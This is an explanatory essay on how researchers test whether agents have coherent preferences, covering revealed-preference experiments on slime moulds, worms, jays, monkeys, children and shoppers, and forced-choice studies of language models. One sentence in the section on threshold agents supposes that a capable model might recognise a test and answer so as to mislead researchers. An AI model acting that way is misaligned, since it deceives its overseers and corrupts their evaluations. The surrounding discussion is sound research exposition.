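Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 1,000 junctions, each with four exits. A table of which exit to take at each junction to reach one address needs 2,000 bits, two per junction. Naming the address as the robot's goal takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,024 places. The observer also needs a map and a method for planning routes, but can reuse them for every address. For 100 addresses, the tables need 200,000 bits, while the goals need 1,000 bits plus the map and the method. Shah's utility function for a twitching robot saves no bits, because it has to list every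 twitch.

This proposal could be false. A judge who never accepts gifts follows a simple rule, but a utility function over outcomes that always led to the same behaviour might be complicated. The participant agreed that simple policies often describe realistic agents better, and wasn't sure that any coherence argument supported the proposal. Simplicity also depends on the language of the description, so an observer has to choose the language beforehand too. Otherwise they could invent a single word for the entire list of twitches.

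The third step is to choose a rival explanation that predicts something different. Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble doing this in a later conversation. Ngo suggested giving someone of well below average intelligence an economics textbook to study for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 simple questions and comparing the answers. But Yudkowsky thought a language model could give good answers about economics without being able to do science, so even a clear win for GPT-3 wouldn't have settled their disagreement.

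### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, worked out how to make such a comparison. They describe a system either as an agent, which pursues a goal, or as a device, which simply reacts to its inputs. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, then after watching the system, we should believe that

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

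P(behaviour | agent) is an average over the goals the agent might have and how often it might make mistakes. For the device, the average is over possible ways of reacting. A description that allows for many kinds of behaviour can't give a high probability to all of them, so an observer who adds more possible goals to explain everything has to spread the probability more thinly.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent would want to reach a balloon, while a device would react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went round in circles, the device description fitted far better. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. They also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle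 moved at random, neither description fitted well, but the formula gave a 92% chance that it was a device.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. The device description fitted this behavior better than an agent description with one fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change goals occasionally, the agent description fitted much better than either. A system can therefore pursue goals effectively without having stable preferences.

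Suppose a mouse comes to a fork in a maze ten times. The cheese is on the left five times and on the right five times, and the mouse goes to the cheese in four of the five trials on each side. Overall, the mouse chooses the cheese eight times and turns left five times.

If the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes at an unknown rate, with every rate equally likely beforehand, the probability of exactly this sequence of choices is

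(8! × 2!) / 11! = 1/495

If it is a device that ignores the cheese and turns left at some unknown rate, the probability is

(5! × 5!) / 11! = 1/2,772

The formula then gives an 85% chance that the mouse is an agent. But it could also be a device that turns left at one unknown rate when it smells cheese on the left, and at another when it smells cheese on the right. In that case, the probability is

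[(4! × 1!) / 6!]² = 1/900

The mouse made the same choices, but the chance that it is an agent is now only 65% because the rival explanation was better. An experimenter could learn more by putting up a barrier so that the mouse had to walk away from the smell to reach the cheese. An agent that knew the maze would take the detour, while the device would usually walk into the barrier.

### How much better than chance?

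MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is trying to maximise a given utility function than by guessing at random. They model an imperfect maximiser that chooses better actions more often. For a single decision, the probability that it takes action a is

P(a) = e^(β × EU(a)) / [the sum of e^(β × EU(b)) over every available action b]

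EU(a) is the action's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the system chooses well. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the best action. We find the β that best fits the observed choices. If there are n actions to choose from, the score is

G = average of ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n)

Suppose the mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best β is ln 2, which gives the cheese a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

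G = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. Over all ten trials, our mouse's choices are about seven times as likely under this model as under coin flips. That is only modest evidence, because we fitted β after seeing the choices, and a mouse that really flipped coins would do at least as well about 11% of the time. (A mouse that avoided the cheese on eight trials would also score 0.19, because β can be negative.)

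MacDermott and colleagues also found that an agent that always behaves optimally scores lower when its goal is easier to reach. This makes sense because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. If the utility function can reward the actions themselves, every system that behaves predictably can get the highest possible score, including the twitching robot. We can prevent this by leaving actions out of the utility function. But if we also leave out an outcome that the system pursues, the score may be too low. For example, a mouse that ignores the cheese and always runs to the warmest corner will seem aimless to someone who records only what it eats.

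Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. With two mice, one might walk away from the cheese to mislead the other, and we would have to model what each thinks the other is thinking.

Despite these problems, we can still use the scores to compare two mice if the maze, the outcomes and the rival explanation are the same for both. But we can't use a single score to say how goal-directed a mouse is in general.

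A high score also doesn't show that an agent maximises expected utility. If the only possible outcomes are cheese and no cheese, any mouse that prefers a higher chance of cheese will fit the theory, even if it greatly exaggerates small probabilities. To test the Independence axiom, we need at least three outcomes, as in the Allais paradox. We also need to compare expected utility with a rival model in which the agent pursues goals but weighs risks differently.

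### What each claim requires

The evidence we need depends on which agents the claim is about:

| Claim | Which agents to test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| All agents are coherent in some respect | Many different kinds, including disorderly ones | One clear exception |
| All capable agents are | Several kinds above a stated level of capability, and weaker ones for comparison | A capable exception |
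| The threshold agent for some effect is | Agents as close as possible to being able to produce that effect | Inconsistencies that would make the prediction fail |

Testing the first claim requires a definition of "agent" that doesn't already include coherence. If the definition excludes anything with circular preferences, no experiment could find an exception.

To test whether capability makes agents coherent, we also have to compare agents of different capability on the same test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* instead reports an experiment that tested one language model on mazes of different difficulty. The model chose the best move less often as the mazes got larger and had more walls. This shows how difficulty affected that model. But if a weak model were tested on large mazes and a strong one on small mazes, the strong model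 would look more goal-directed even if the two performed equally well on the same mazes.

The same experiment shows why counting successes isn't enough. In one maze, the researchers included a key that didn't open anything. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of runs but also picked up the useless key in 17% of them, which the success rate alone wouldn't show.

Even giving every agent the same test can mislead us if the test is too hard for the weaker ones. Suppose two models have to find the cheapest of several holidays. The weak model adds up the prices correctly 70% of the time and finds the cheapest holiday equally often. The strong model always adds correctly but finds the cheapest holiday only 85% of the time. The strong model scores higher, but the weak one may make better use of the totals it gets right. We therefore have to measure their arithmetic separately, or use prices that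 both can add.

Stronger models have often had more training. If they turn out to be more coherent, the cause might be the extra training rather than their greater capability. To help separate the two, researchers could compare models that are about equally capable but were trained differently, and models that had similar training but differ in capability.

The threshold agent is the hardest to test because it may not exist yet, and testing it might be dangerous if it did. Researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker agents. Before each new model comes out, they could publish a forecast, for example that the model will violate the Independence axiom in fewer than 5% of choices about large sums of money. If several forecasts succeeded over a wide range of capability, we would have more reason to trust the next one. The tests should involve choices that matter for the prediction, not trivial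 preferences. However, a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test and choose its answers to mislead the researchers.

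## How consistent are the choices of simple organisms and of people?

To learn whether capability makes an agent's choices more coherent, we would like to give the same test to agents of very different ability. Economists have a test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), that suits almost any creature, because the creature only has to choose between goods that it must give something up to get. Researchers have used it on worms, children and supermarket shoppers.

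### Apples, oranges and a wasted dollar

Suppose a shopper has $8 a day to spend on oranges and apples and would always like more of either. On Monday oranges cost $2 each and apples cost $1, and he buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

Each basket costs $8 on the day he buys it. But on Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost only 2 × $2 + 3 × $1 = $7, leaving a dollar for a fourth apple. He turned that down, so he must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost $7, leaving a dollar for another orange, so he must prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's. No utility function fits both choices, and they violate GARP.

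GARP also forbids longer circles, in which someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they fit some utility function that rises with the amount of each good.

Nearly everyone breaks the rule if they make enough choices, so researchers also measure how badly they break it. For any fraction e between 0 and 1, we can decide to count a chosen basket as at least as good as another only if

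cost of the other basket ≤ e × cost of the chosen basket

with both costs at the prices of the day. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the fruit shopper, the other basket cost $7 and the chosen one $8, so the index is 7/8, or 0.875. We can say that he wasted up to 12.5% of his money. A trader who could buy at either day's prices would make $1 on each basket, or $2 out of the $16 the shopper spent, which is the money pump again.

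Afriat's index has become the most common measure of consistency, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026). It depends only on the worst contradiction, so one careless purchase can lower it as much as twenty would. Other measures count how many choices a researcher would have to discard, or how much money a trader could extract. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four measures in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* and found that they mostly agree, with an average correlation of 0.81.

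### Random shoppers obey the law of demand

A test is informative only if an agent without consistent preferences would probably fail it. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker imagined consumers who pick a basket at random from those that use up their budget. Suppose thousands of them have $8 each for apples and oranges. On average they spend $4 on apples, which buys four apples at $1 or two at $2. Average demand therefore falls as the price rises, as textbook theory predicts, though none of them is trying to achieve anything. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*, notes that Becker reached the same conclusion about consumers who ignore prices and try to buy what they bought before.

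We learn little about an animal's preferences from seeing it buy less when the price goes up. In some experiments, rats and pigeons press levers for food, and the experimenter sets the price by changing how much food each press delivers. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry report in *GARP for Kids* that 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons took less of a food when its price rose, even when their budget still covered their old diet. They add that this test is much less rigorous than the ones researchers use on humans.

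GARP is harder to pass by luck, but how much harder depends on the prices. If prices stay the same and only the budget changes, a shopper who spends everything can't fail. In the fruit example, five baskets of whole fruit cost exactly $8 on Tuesday, and three of them are consistent with Monday's purchase. Someone who chose among the five at random would pass 60% of the time.

Hammond and Traub (2012), in *A Three-Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference*, give a similar example with a budget of $100, where a random chooser passes 55.6% of the time. The pass rate rises to 77.8% if small mistakes are allowed by accepting an index of 0.9. They therefore designed a harder test, in which the computer drew each new budget to pass through or near a student's earlier choices. Only 49% of the 41 students made choices that satisfied GARP exactly.

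### A perfect score without expected utility

Even an agent that passes a hard GARP test may not maximise expected utility. Afriat's theorem guarantees that a utility function over baskets fits its choices, but that function need not weight outcomes by their probabilities. When the baskets are gambles, an agent can rank them consistently and still violate expected-utility theory.

A common experiment asks people to divide points between two accounts, and a coin toss then decides which account pays out. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other. Someone who always put everything in the left-hand account would get a perfect GARP score, because their choices fit a utility function that counts only left-hand points. But left-hand points would often cost more, and then putting everything in the right-hand account would give the same chance of a larger prize.

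*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some probabilities are unknown. There are three assets, which we can call red, white and blue, and only one will pay. White has a known one-in-three chance of paying, and red and blue share the other two thirds in unknown proportions.

Suppose a unit of red costs $1, white $2 and blue $3. Someone with $14 buys 3 red, 4 white and 1 blue. The prices of red and blue then swap, and the same person, again with $14, buys 1 red, 4 white and 3 blue. Each purchase would have cost $18 at the other prices, so the person could not have afforded either one when buying the other, and the choices satisfy GARP.

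In the first purchase, buying 4 red and 3 white instead would have saved a dollar. Keeping the extra unit on white makes sense only if the person thinks red is less likely than white, which means giving red a chance below one third. By the same argument, the second purchase makes sense only if the person gives blue a chance below one third too. But the two chances have to add up to two thirds, so no single set of probabilities fits both purchases, and expected-utility theory can't explain them. The person seems to dislike unknown odds, as Daniel Ellsberg suggested in 1961 that many people do.

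Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people in this experiment. Twenty of them satisfied GARP exactly, and none fitted expected-utility theory exactly. If we accept an index of at least 0.9, the share who fit the theory rises to 28.6%. These figures assume that people treat red and blue as equally likely, but allowing other probabilities made little difference. People were about as consistent here as in a version of the experiment where they knew all three probabilities.

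### A slime mould and an extra dish

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no neurons. It feeds by spreading over its food, so researchers can measure its preferences by where it grows. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found in 2011 that its preferences among foods of different quality changed when they offered it an additional food. Similarly, a diner might prefer fish to chicken but switch to chicken on hearing that the restaurant also has soup. If the value of each food were fixed, a worse third option shouldn't affect the choice between the better two.

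*Decision-making without a brain* compares the slime mould's mistake to similar ones by humans, starlings, honeybees and grey jays, so having a brain doesn't prevent it. But colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants avoid it in some situations, even though no single ant directs the colony.

The same slime mould can choose its diet well. It grows best on a particular ratio of protein to carbohydrate. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which researchers offered it eleven foods, none of which had that ratio. It spread over several of them and ended up with a combination close to its ideal. The review compares this to packing a bag with limited space, a problem that can be very hard for a computer. A cell that couldn't balance its diet would presumably have left few descendants, but it is less clear that being swayed by an extra option would do a cell much harm.

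### What 302 neurons can do

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and eats bacteria. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave it a choice like that of a shopper with a limited budget. They clamped each worm by its middle where two streams of liquid met, one carrying a nutritious bacterium and the other a less nutritious one. The worm could swing its head between the streams. The researchers counted its swallows by using electrodes to detect contractions of its throat.

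A worm that uses a contraction to swallow one food can't use it to swallow the other. Diluting a food raises its price in contractions, because the worm needs more of them to swallow the same number of bacteria. Katzen and colleagues varied the concentrations of both foods to create seven combinations of price and budget. They tested about 200 worms for twelve minutes each.

The worms ate more of a food when it was less dilute. They generally preferred the more nutritious food, but when it was dilute enough, they used most of their feeding contractions on the other one. The researchers found no violations of GARP, whether or not the worms had eaten both foods before.

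This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, for two reasons. The test was easy, since seven random choices would pass it 87% of the time. And each worm faced only one combination, so no worm could contradict itself. The result describes average purchases, which can be consistent even when individuals' choices are not. If every worm had divided its contractions at random, the average worm would have spent half of them on each food at any price. Those averages would also satisfy GARP, for the same reason that Becker's random shoppers obey the law of demand. The evidence against random choice is that the worms shifted their spending towards whichever food got cheaper.

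Katzen and colleagues also used their data to estimate that worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing a harder set of eleven budgets, which random choices pass only 6% of the time. Harbaugh and colleagues had given the same set to schoolchildren, and only 26% of the seven-year-olds passed. These results don't show that worms are more rational than children, because each child had to be consistent individually, while the prediction for worms came from a smooth curve through their averages.

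Worms are also less consistent about smells than they seem to be about food. Katzen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which worms' preferences between pairs of attractive odours were mostly transitive, but with many exceptions. A third odour also sometimes changed the choice between two others. Two studies from 2019 looked for the cause in the worm's sensory cells. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* attributes inconsistent choices to how particular circuits adjust the strength of their signals, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces them to effects inside single neurons. Inconsistency can therefore arise while the worm is still sensing the odours, before anything we would call a decision.

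### Jays, raisins and a wire tube

Grey jays live through the northern winter on food they have hidden, and one bird may hide hundreds of items in a day. In the autumn of 1997, a biologist offered twelve wild jays in Ontario a choice between pairs of wire tubes containing raisins. To get more raisins, a jay had to hop further into a tube, where it presumably felt less safe. There were three options:

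| Option | Raisins | Distance into the tube |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 28 cm |
| Middle | 2 | 42 cm |
| Far | 3 | 56 cm |

Each jay chose fifty times between each pair of options. On average, the jays took the near option over the middle one 71% of the time, and the middle over the far one 82% of the time. If their preferences were transitive, they should have favoured the near option over the far one at least as strongly, but they took it only 48% of the time. Five of the twelve jays had circular preferences, choosing far over near more often than not, but each of these reversals was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

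A simple rule would produce this pattern. Suppose a jay ignores one extra raisin when it means going deeper into a tube, but takes notice of two. It will then prefer near to middle and middle to far, and may still be tempted by the far option over the near one. The car buyer who ignored small differences in price had the same problem. The rule saves thought, and an animal that hides food all day may rarely lose much by it. (The circle might even benefit the jays, as in the models of adaptive inconsistency.)

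In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith found that adding another option changed the preferences of jays and bees between the two original ones. This makes it harder to claim that animals are always coherent about the problems they evolved to solve. Jays collect food for the winter in the wild, though not from wire tubes, and honeybees regularly choose where to feed.

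### Monkeys and the four axioms

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at Cambridge has used monkeys to test some of the axioms about gambles, which GARP doesn't test. The monkeys choose between pictures on a screen, receive fruit juice as a reward, and learn what the pictures mean from long experience. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, two monkeys had more than 10,000 practice trials with each gamble. They then chose the gamble over a guaranteed drink the size of its smaller prize, and took a guaranteed drink the size of its larger prize over the gamble. Anyone who prefers more juice to less should do the same, whatever they think about risk.

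*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys passed a test of Continuity much like the holidaymaker's choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, with gambles in place of cities.

The monkeys did worse on Independence. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, found that the monkeys violated it and explained the violations by probability weighting, which means acting as if some probabilities were larger or smaller than they are.

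Suppose a small drink of juice has a utility of 1 and a large one 1.3. A monkey that doesn't weight probabilities should prefer a 90% chance of the large drink (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17) to the small one for certain. It should also prefer a 45% chance of the large drink to a 50% chance of the small one, since both chances have been halved. But suppose the monkey treats 90% as 0.7, 50% as 0.42 and 45% as 0.4, while a certainty still counts as 1. The 90% chance of the large drink is then worth 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, so the monkey takes the certain small drink. In the second choice, the 45% chance of the large drink is worth 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 and the 50% chance of the small one is worth 0.42, so it chooses the chance of the large one. Allais described this same pattern in choices about money.

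*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* reports choices of this kind by two monkeys, over 34 and 26 daily sessions, and by 126 people. Attitudes to risk again varied with the probability of reward. If monkeys and people depart from the theory in the same way, the monkeys' lack of education is unlikely to be the cause. The departures are also predictable, so an observer who knows how an animal weights probabilities can forecast its choices better than one who assumes it maximises expected utility. But the monkey results come from only two animals choosing between pictures in a laboratory, and may not tell us much about monkeys in the wild.

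### Do abler people choose more consistently?

Comparing species confuses ability with almost everything else. People are easier to compare, since they can all take the same test.

Harbaugh and colleagues asked 31 children aged about seven, 42 aged about eleven and 55 economics undergraduates to pick a bundle of potato chips and fruit juice from each of eleven lists. Each participant then received the bundle they had picked from one of the lists, so they had a reason to choose what they wanted.

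| | Average number of violations | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| Age 7 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Age 11 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% |
| Random choices | 8.3 | 2% |

The random choices in the last row are weighted by the overall popularity of each bundle. Even the youngest children were much more consistent than that, and most of the improvement with age came between seven and eleven. The undergraduates were ten years older than the eleven-year-olds and had got into university, yet they were barely more consistent. A harder test might have shown a larger difference. Among 37 of the eleven-year-olds, those with better mathematics scores made somewhat fewer violations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

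Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried the test on economics graduate students and professors. Many of them knew the theory and cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they liked. Most therefore chose as much as possible of one good, which they knew would keep their choices consistent. An agent that knows what coherence is can evidently choose coherently on purpose, by giving up options it would prefer.

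Adults vary more. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices involving the two accounts and the coin toss. The average efficiency index was 0.881, so a typical person wasted up to about 12% of their budget. Less educated people wasted 2.6 percentage points more than highly educated people, people with low incomes 3.3 points more than people with high incomes, and older people 5.1 points more than young people. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced twice as many choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

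Choi and colleagues also compared households with similar incomes and education. If the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, the household had 15–19% more wealth. This is only a correlation, and the main estimate used 517 households, but we would expect it if a general ability to make good decisions affected both people's choices in the experiment and their savings.

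The same people were considerably less consistent by a stricter standard. Both accounts were equally likely to pay, so a sensible person would have no favourite and would never put more points in the more expensive one. To check this, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped. Someone who treated the accounts alike would be just as consistent with the copies included, but the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

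### Consistent in the laboratory, erratic in the supermarket

If consistency were a general ability, people who choose more consistently in one setting should also do so in another. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They used two years of purchase records to calculate how consistently each customer divided their monthly spending between meat and vegetables. They then recruited 1,055 of these customers for a version of the coin-toss experiment in a nearby shop.

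The average consistency index was almost the same in both settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, so someone who was very consistent about risky accounts was no more likely than anyone else to be consistent about pork and cabbage. Chen and colleagues found this with all four measures of consistency.

Measurement noise may be part of the explanation, because noisy scores can hide a real correlation. Supermarket customers have no clear budget for meat and vegetables, so the researchers had to reconstruct one from receipts. When they compared each person's choices with random reshufflings of the same spending, 77% of people were clearly better than random in the experiment, but only 23% were in the supermarket. People may also have bought food for guests, or their tastes may have changed.

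However, people who were more consistent in one task tended to be more consistent in others that looked similar. Another 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations in consistency between these tasks ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. Chen and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.51 between choices about risk and choices about waiting, using data from Kim and colleagues' 2018 evaluation of an education programme. Practice may also improve consistency, as the customers' average index in the risky task rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second.

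People who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. Scores on a short intelligence test of pattern puzzles didn't predict consistency in either setting, but they did predict how well people avoided clearly worse gambles, such as putting more points in the more expensive account. Intelligence therefore seems to have helped people see which gamble was better without making their choices more consistent. People with higher incomes or more education didn't have significantly higher GARP scores in this experiment, though they did in the Netherlands.

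Experience in one market can sometimes make people more consistent when they choose among unrelated goods. Economists who gave a GARP test at a sports-card show found that people who had taken part in the card market made nearly three fewer violations, though the test had nothing to do with cards. Years of trading seem to predict a person's consistency at least as well as intelligence does.

### Level or breadth?

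Among the species in these experiments, greater ability doesn't reliably go with greater consistency. A slime mould balances its diet well, but adding another food option disrupts its choices. Worms respond sensibly when food is harder to get but choose inconsistently between smells, and jays choose inconsistently when offered raisins. The link is clearer among people, since seven-year-olds are less consistent than eleven-year-olds and educated Dutch adults are more consistent than others. But the results for supermarket customers suggest that we can't summarise a person's consistency with one number.

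A better predictor of consistency may be whether something has corrected the agent's mistakes on that kind of choice. Natural selection has done this for the slime mould's diet, and weekly shopping may do it for a customer. The rule doesn't fit every case neatly, as the jays show, and to test it researchers would have to predict beforehand which choices an animal would get right.

If the rule is roughly correct, the range of things an agent does could matter more than how capable it is. A worm with two foods has only one exchange rate to keep consistent, the amount of one food that makes up for losing some of the other. An agent that trades off ten goods has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 such rates, one for each pair, and they all have to be consistent with one another. The system that bought office supplies and made deliveries wasted money because it was inconsistent about just one rate, the price of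 an hour.

Chen and colleagues measured, on a small scale, how much consistency falls when choices from different situations are combined. They divided each customer's purchases into those made at mealtimes and those made at other times. Each half had an average consistency index of about 0.936. Combining any two sets of choices creates more opportunities for contradiction, so they compared the result with randomly chosen halves. Combining mealtime purchases with the others lowered the index by 0.035, compared with 0.030 for the random halves. Customers therefore had slightly different preferences at different times of day, but the extra inconsistency amounted to only half a percent of their spending. A different time of day is a small change in situation, and we don't know how much the index would fall if we combined someone's grocery shopping with their career and investment choices.

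An agent could become more capable by getting better at one job, which gives it more practice at the same trade-offs, or by taking on new jobs, which bring trade-offs where its mistakes may not have been corrected yet. The threshold agent for crashing a stock market might only need to be good at one job, and could then be very consistent in its choices about shares even if it handled everything else badly. If crashing the market required it to manage money, people and machinery together, skill with any one of them would be poor evidence that it would weigh them consistently against each other.

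## Do language models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable?

A language model learns by predicting large amounts of text, and people use it for more kinds of work than any jay or supermarket customer takes on. The same model may fix a program and help someone write a wedding speech. If doing more kinds of work makes an agent less consistent, language models should be very inconsistent. They are also unusually easy to test, because researchers can ask a weak model and a strong one the same thousand questions.

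### How do researchers elicit a model's preferences?

Most studies of language models' preferences use forced choices. The researcher describes two states of the world, labelled A and B, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asks the model to reply with the letter of the one it would prefer. The answer may vary between attempts and with the order of the options, so the researcher asks several times in both orders and records how often the model chose each option.

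The next step is to look for utilities that would explain these frequencies. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a random-utility model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ turns a distance into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 0, a horse 1 and a flat in New York 2, each with a variance of ½. The model should then choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the flat over the horse 84% of the time, and the flat over the kayak about 98% of the time. Researchers fit the utilities to some of the choices and check how well they predict the rest.

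They also measure how often the model's preferences among three outcomes form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. A falling cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model's ranking is becoming more orderly or just that the model is choosing at random less often.

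### Do larger models have fewer cycles?

Mazeika and colleagues tried this with 500 outcomes and 23 language models (18 that anyone can download and five proprietary). Larger models, which also did better on a standard exam, were more decisive and had fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, the cycle rate fell below 1%.

The utilities also partly matched the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typos to them or put them in the middle of a long programming task.

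Some answers depended on the order in which the options were listed. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever was labelled A. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always picking the same letter is how a model expresses indifference when forced to choose. When they averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, the utilities predicted the models' other choices much better. Indifference seems a reasonable reading of GPT-4o's answers about the car, though it may not explain every model that favours one letter.

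One kind of inconsistency may grow as models get larger. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbola better, meaning that the value of a delayed sum falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a model divides any sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months of delay. It will take $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, because $1,150 / 1.2 is $958. But it will prefer $1,150 in fourteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because their discounted values are $479 and $455. If it still discounts this way a year later, it will reverse its choice, much like Laibson's consumer with her three days of food.

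Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the basic procedure on seven newer models. For each model and subject, a single ranking predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the choices they had held back, averaging 94.4%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 93.6%, two points behind the best model, so a recent model doesn't have to be large to be consistent on this measure.

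### A larger flat and a kayak

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) points out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices but harder to predict choices about new cases. For example, a model that prefers a large flat to a small flat, and a small flat to a kayak, should prefer the large flat to the kayak. If it prefers the kayak, its preferences are circular, but a list that left out the large flat would not reveal this.

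To test this, they took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each, making a ladder of seven rungs. They kept the 100 ladders whose order GPT-5.5 had confirmed, and had each model compare every rung with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. For a given ladder and comparison statement, a model passes if it never chooses a higher rung less often than a lower one. For example, a model passes if it chooses the rungs, from lowest to highest, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time, but it would fail if the 65% were 48%, because the rung below was chosen 50% of the time.

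The table gives the percentage of passes for models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, which here means writing out some thoughts before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
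| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and even the tiny GPT-5.4-Nano did better with reasoning than GPT-5.4 did without it. Within this family, reasoning mattered more than size. In other families, reasoning helped only a little, and it made GLM-4.5 worse. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

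When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures don't seem to come from confusion about which rung is better. For example, the models preferred the large flat to the small one, but their choices between each flat and a kayak weren't always consistent with that preference.

The pass mark is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. On average, a curve that moves in only one direction accounts for about 93% of the variation in the models' choices, so many of the failures must have been minor. Some rungs may also have been too similar for a model to tell apart. The test is lenient in another way, because a model that prefers the kayak to every flat, or every flat to the kayak, passes automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, and its curves are also unusually level. Preferring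 every flat to a kayak is coherent, but it gives a model fewer chances to be inconsistent.

### When the model has to do the work

A model can state a preference about a hypothetical outcome without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another, they chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI collection of realistic work. They had to name their choice on the first line and then begin.

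On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Some models strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed. Without the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation was −0.60.

The professional tasks showed a similar trend at first, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.63 on six alternative measures of capability. But without the seven most biased models, the correlation on the main measure was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. With 13 models left, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.35.

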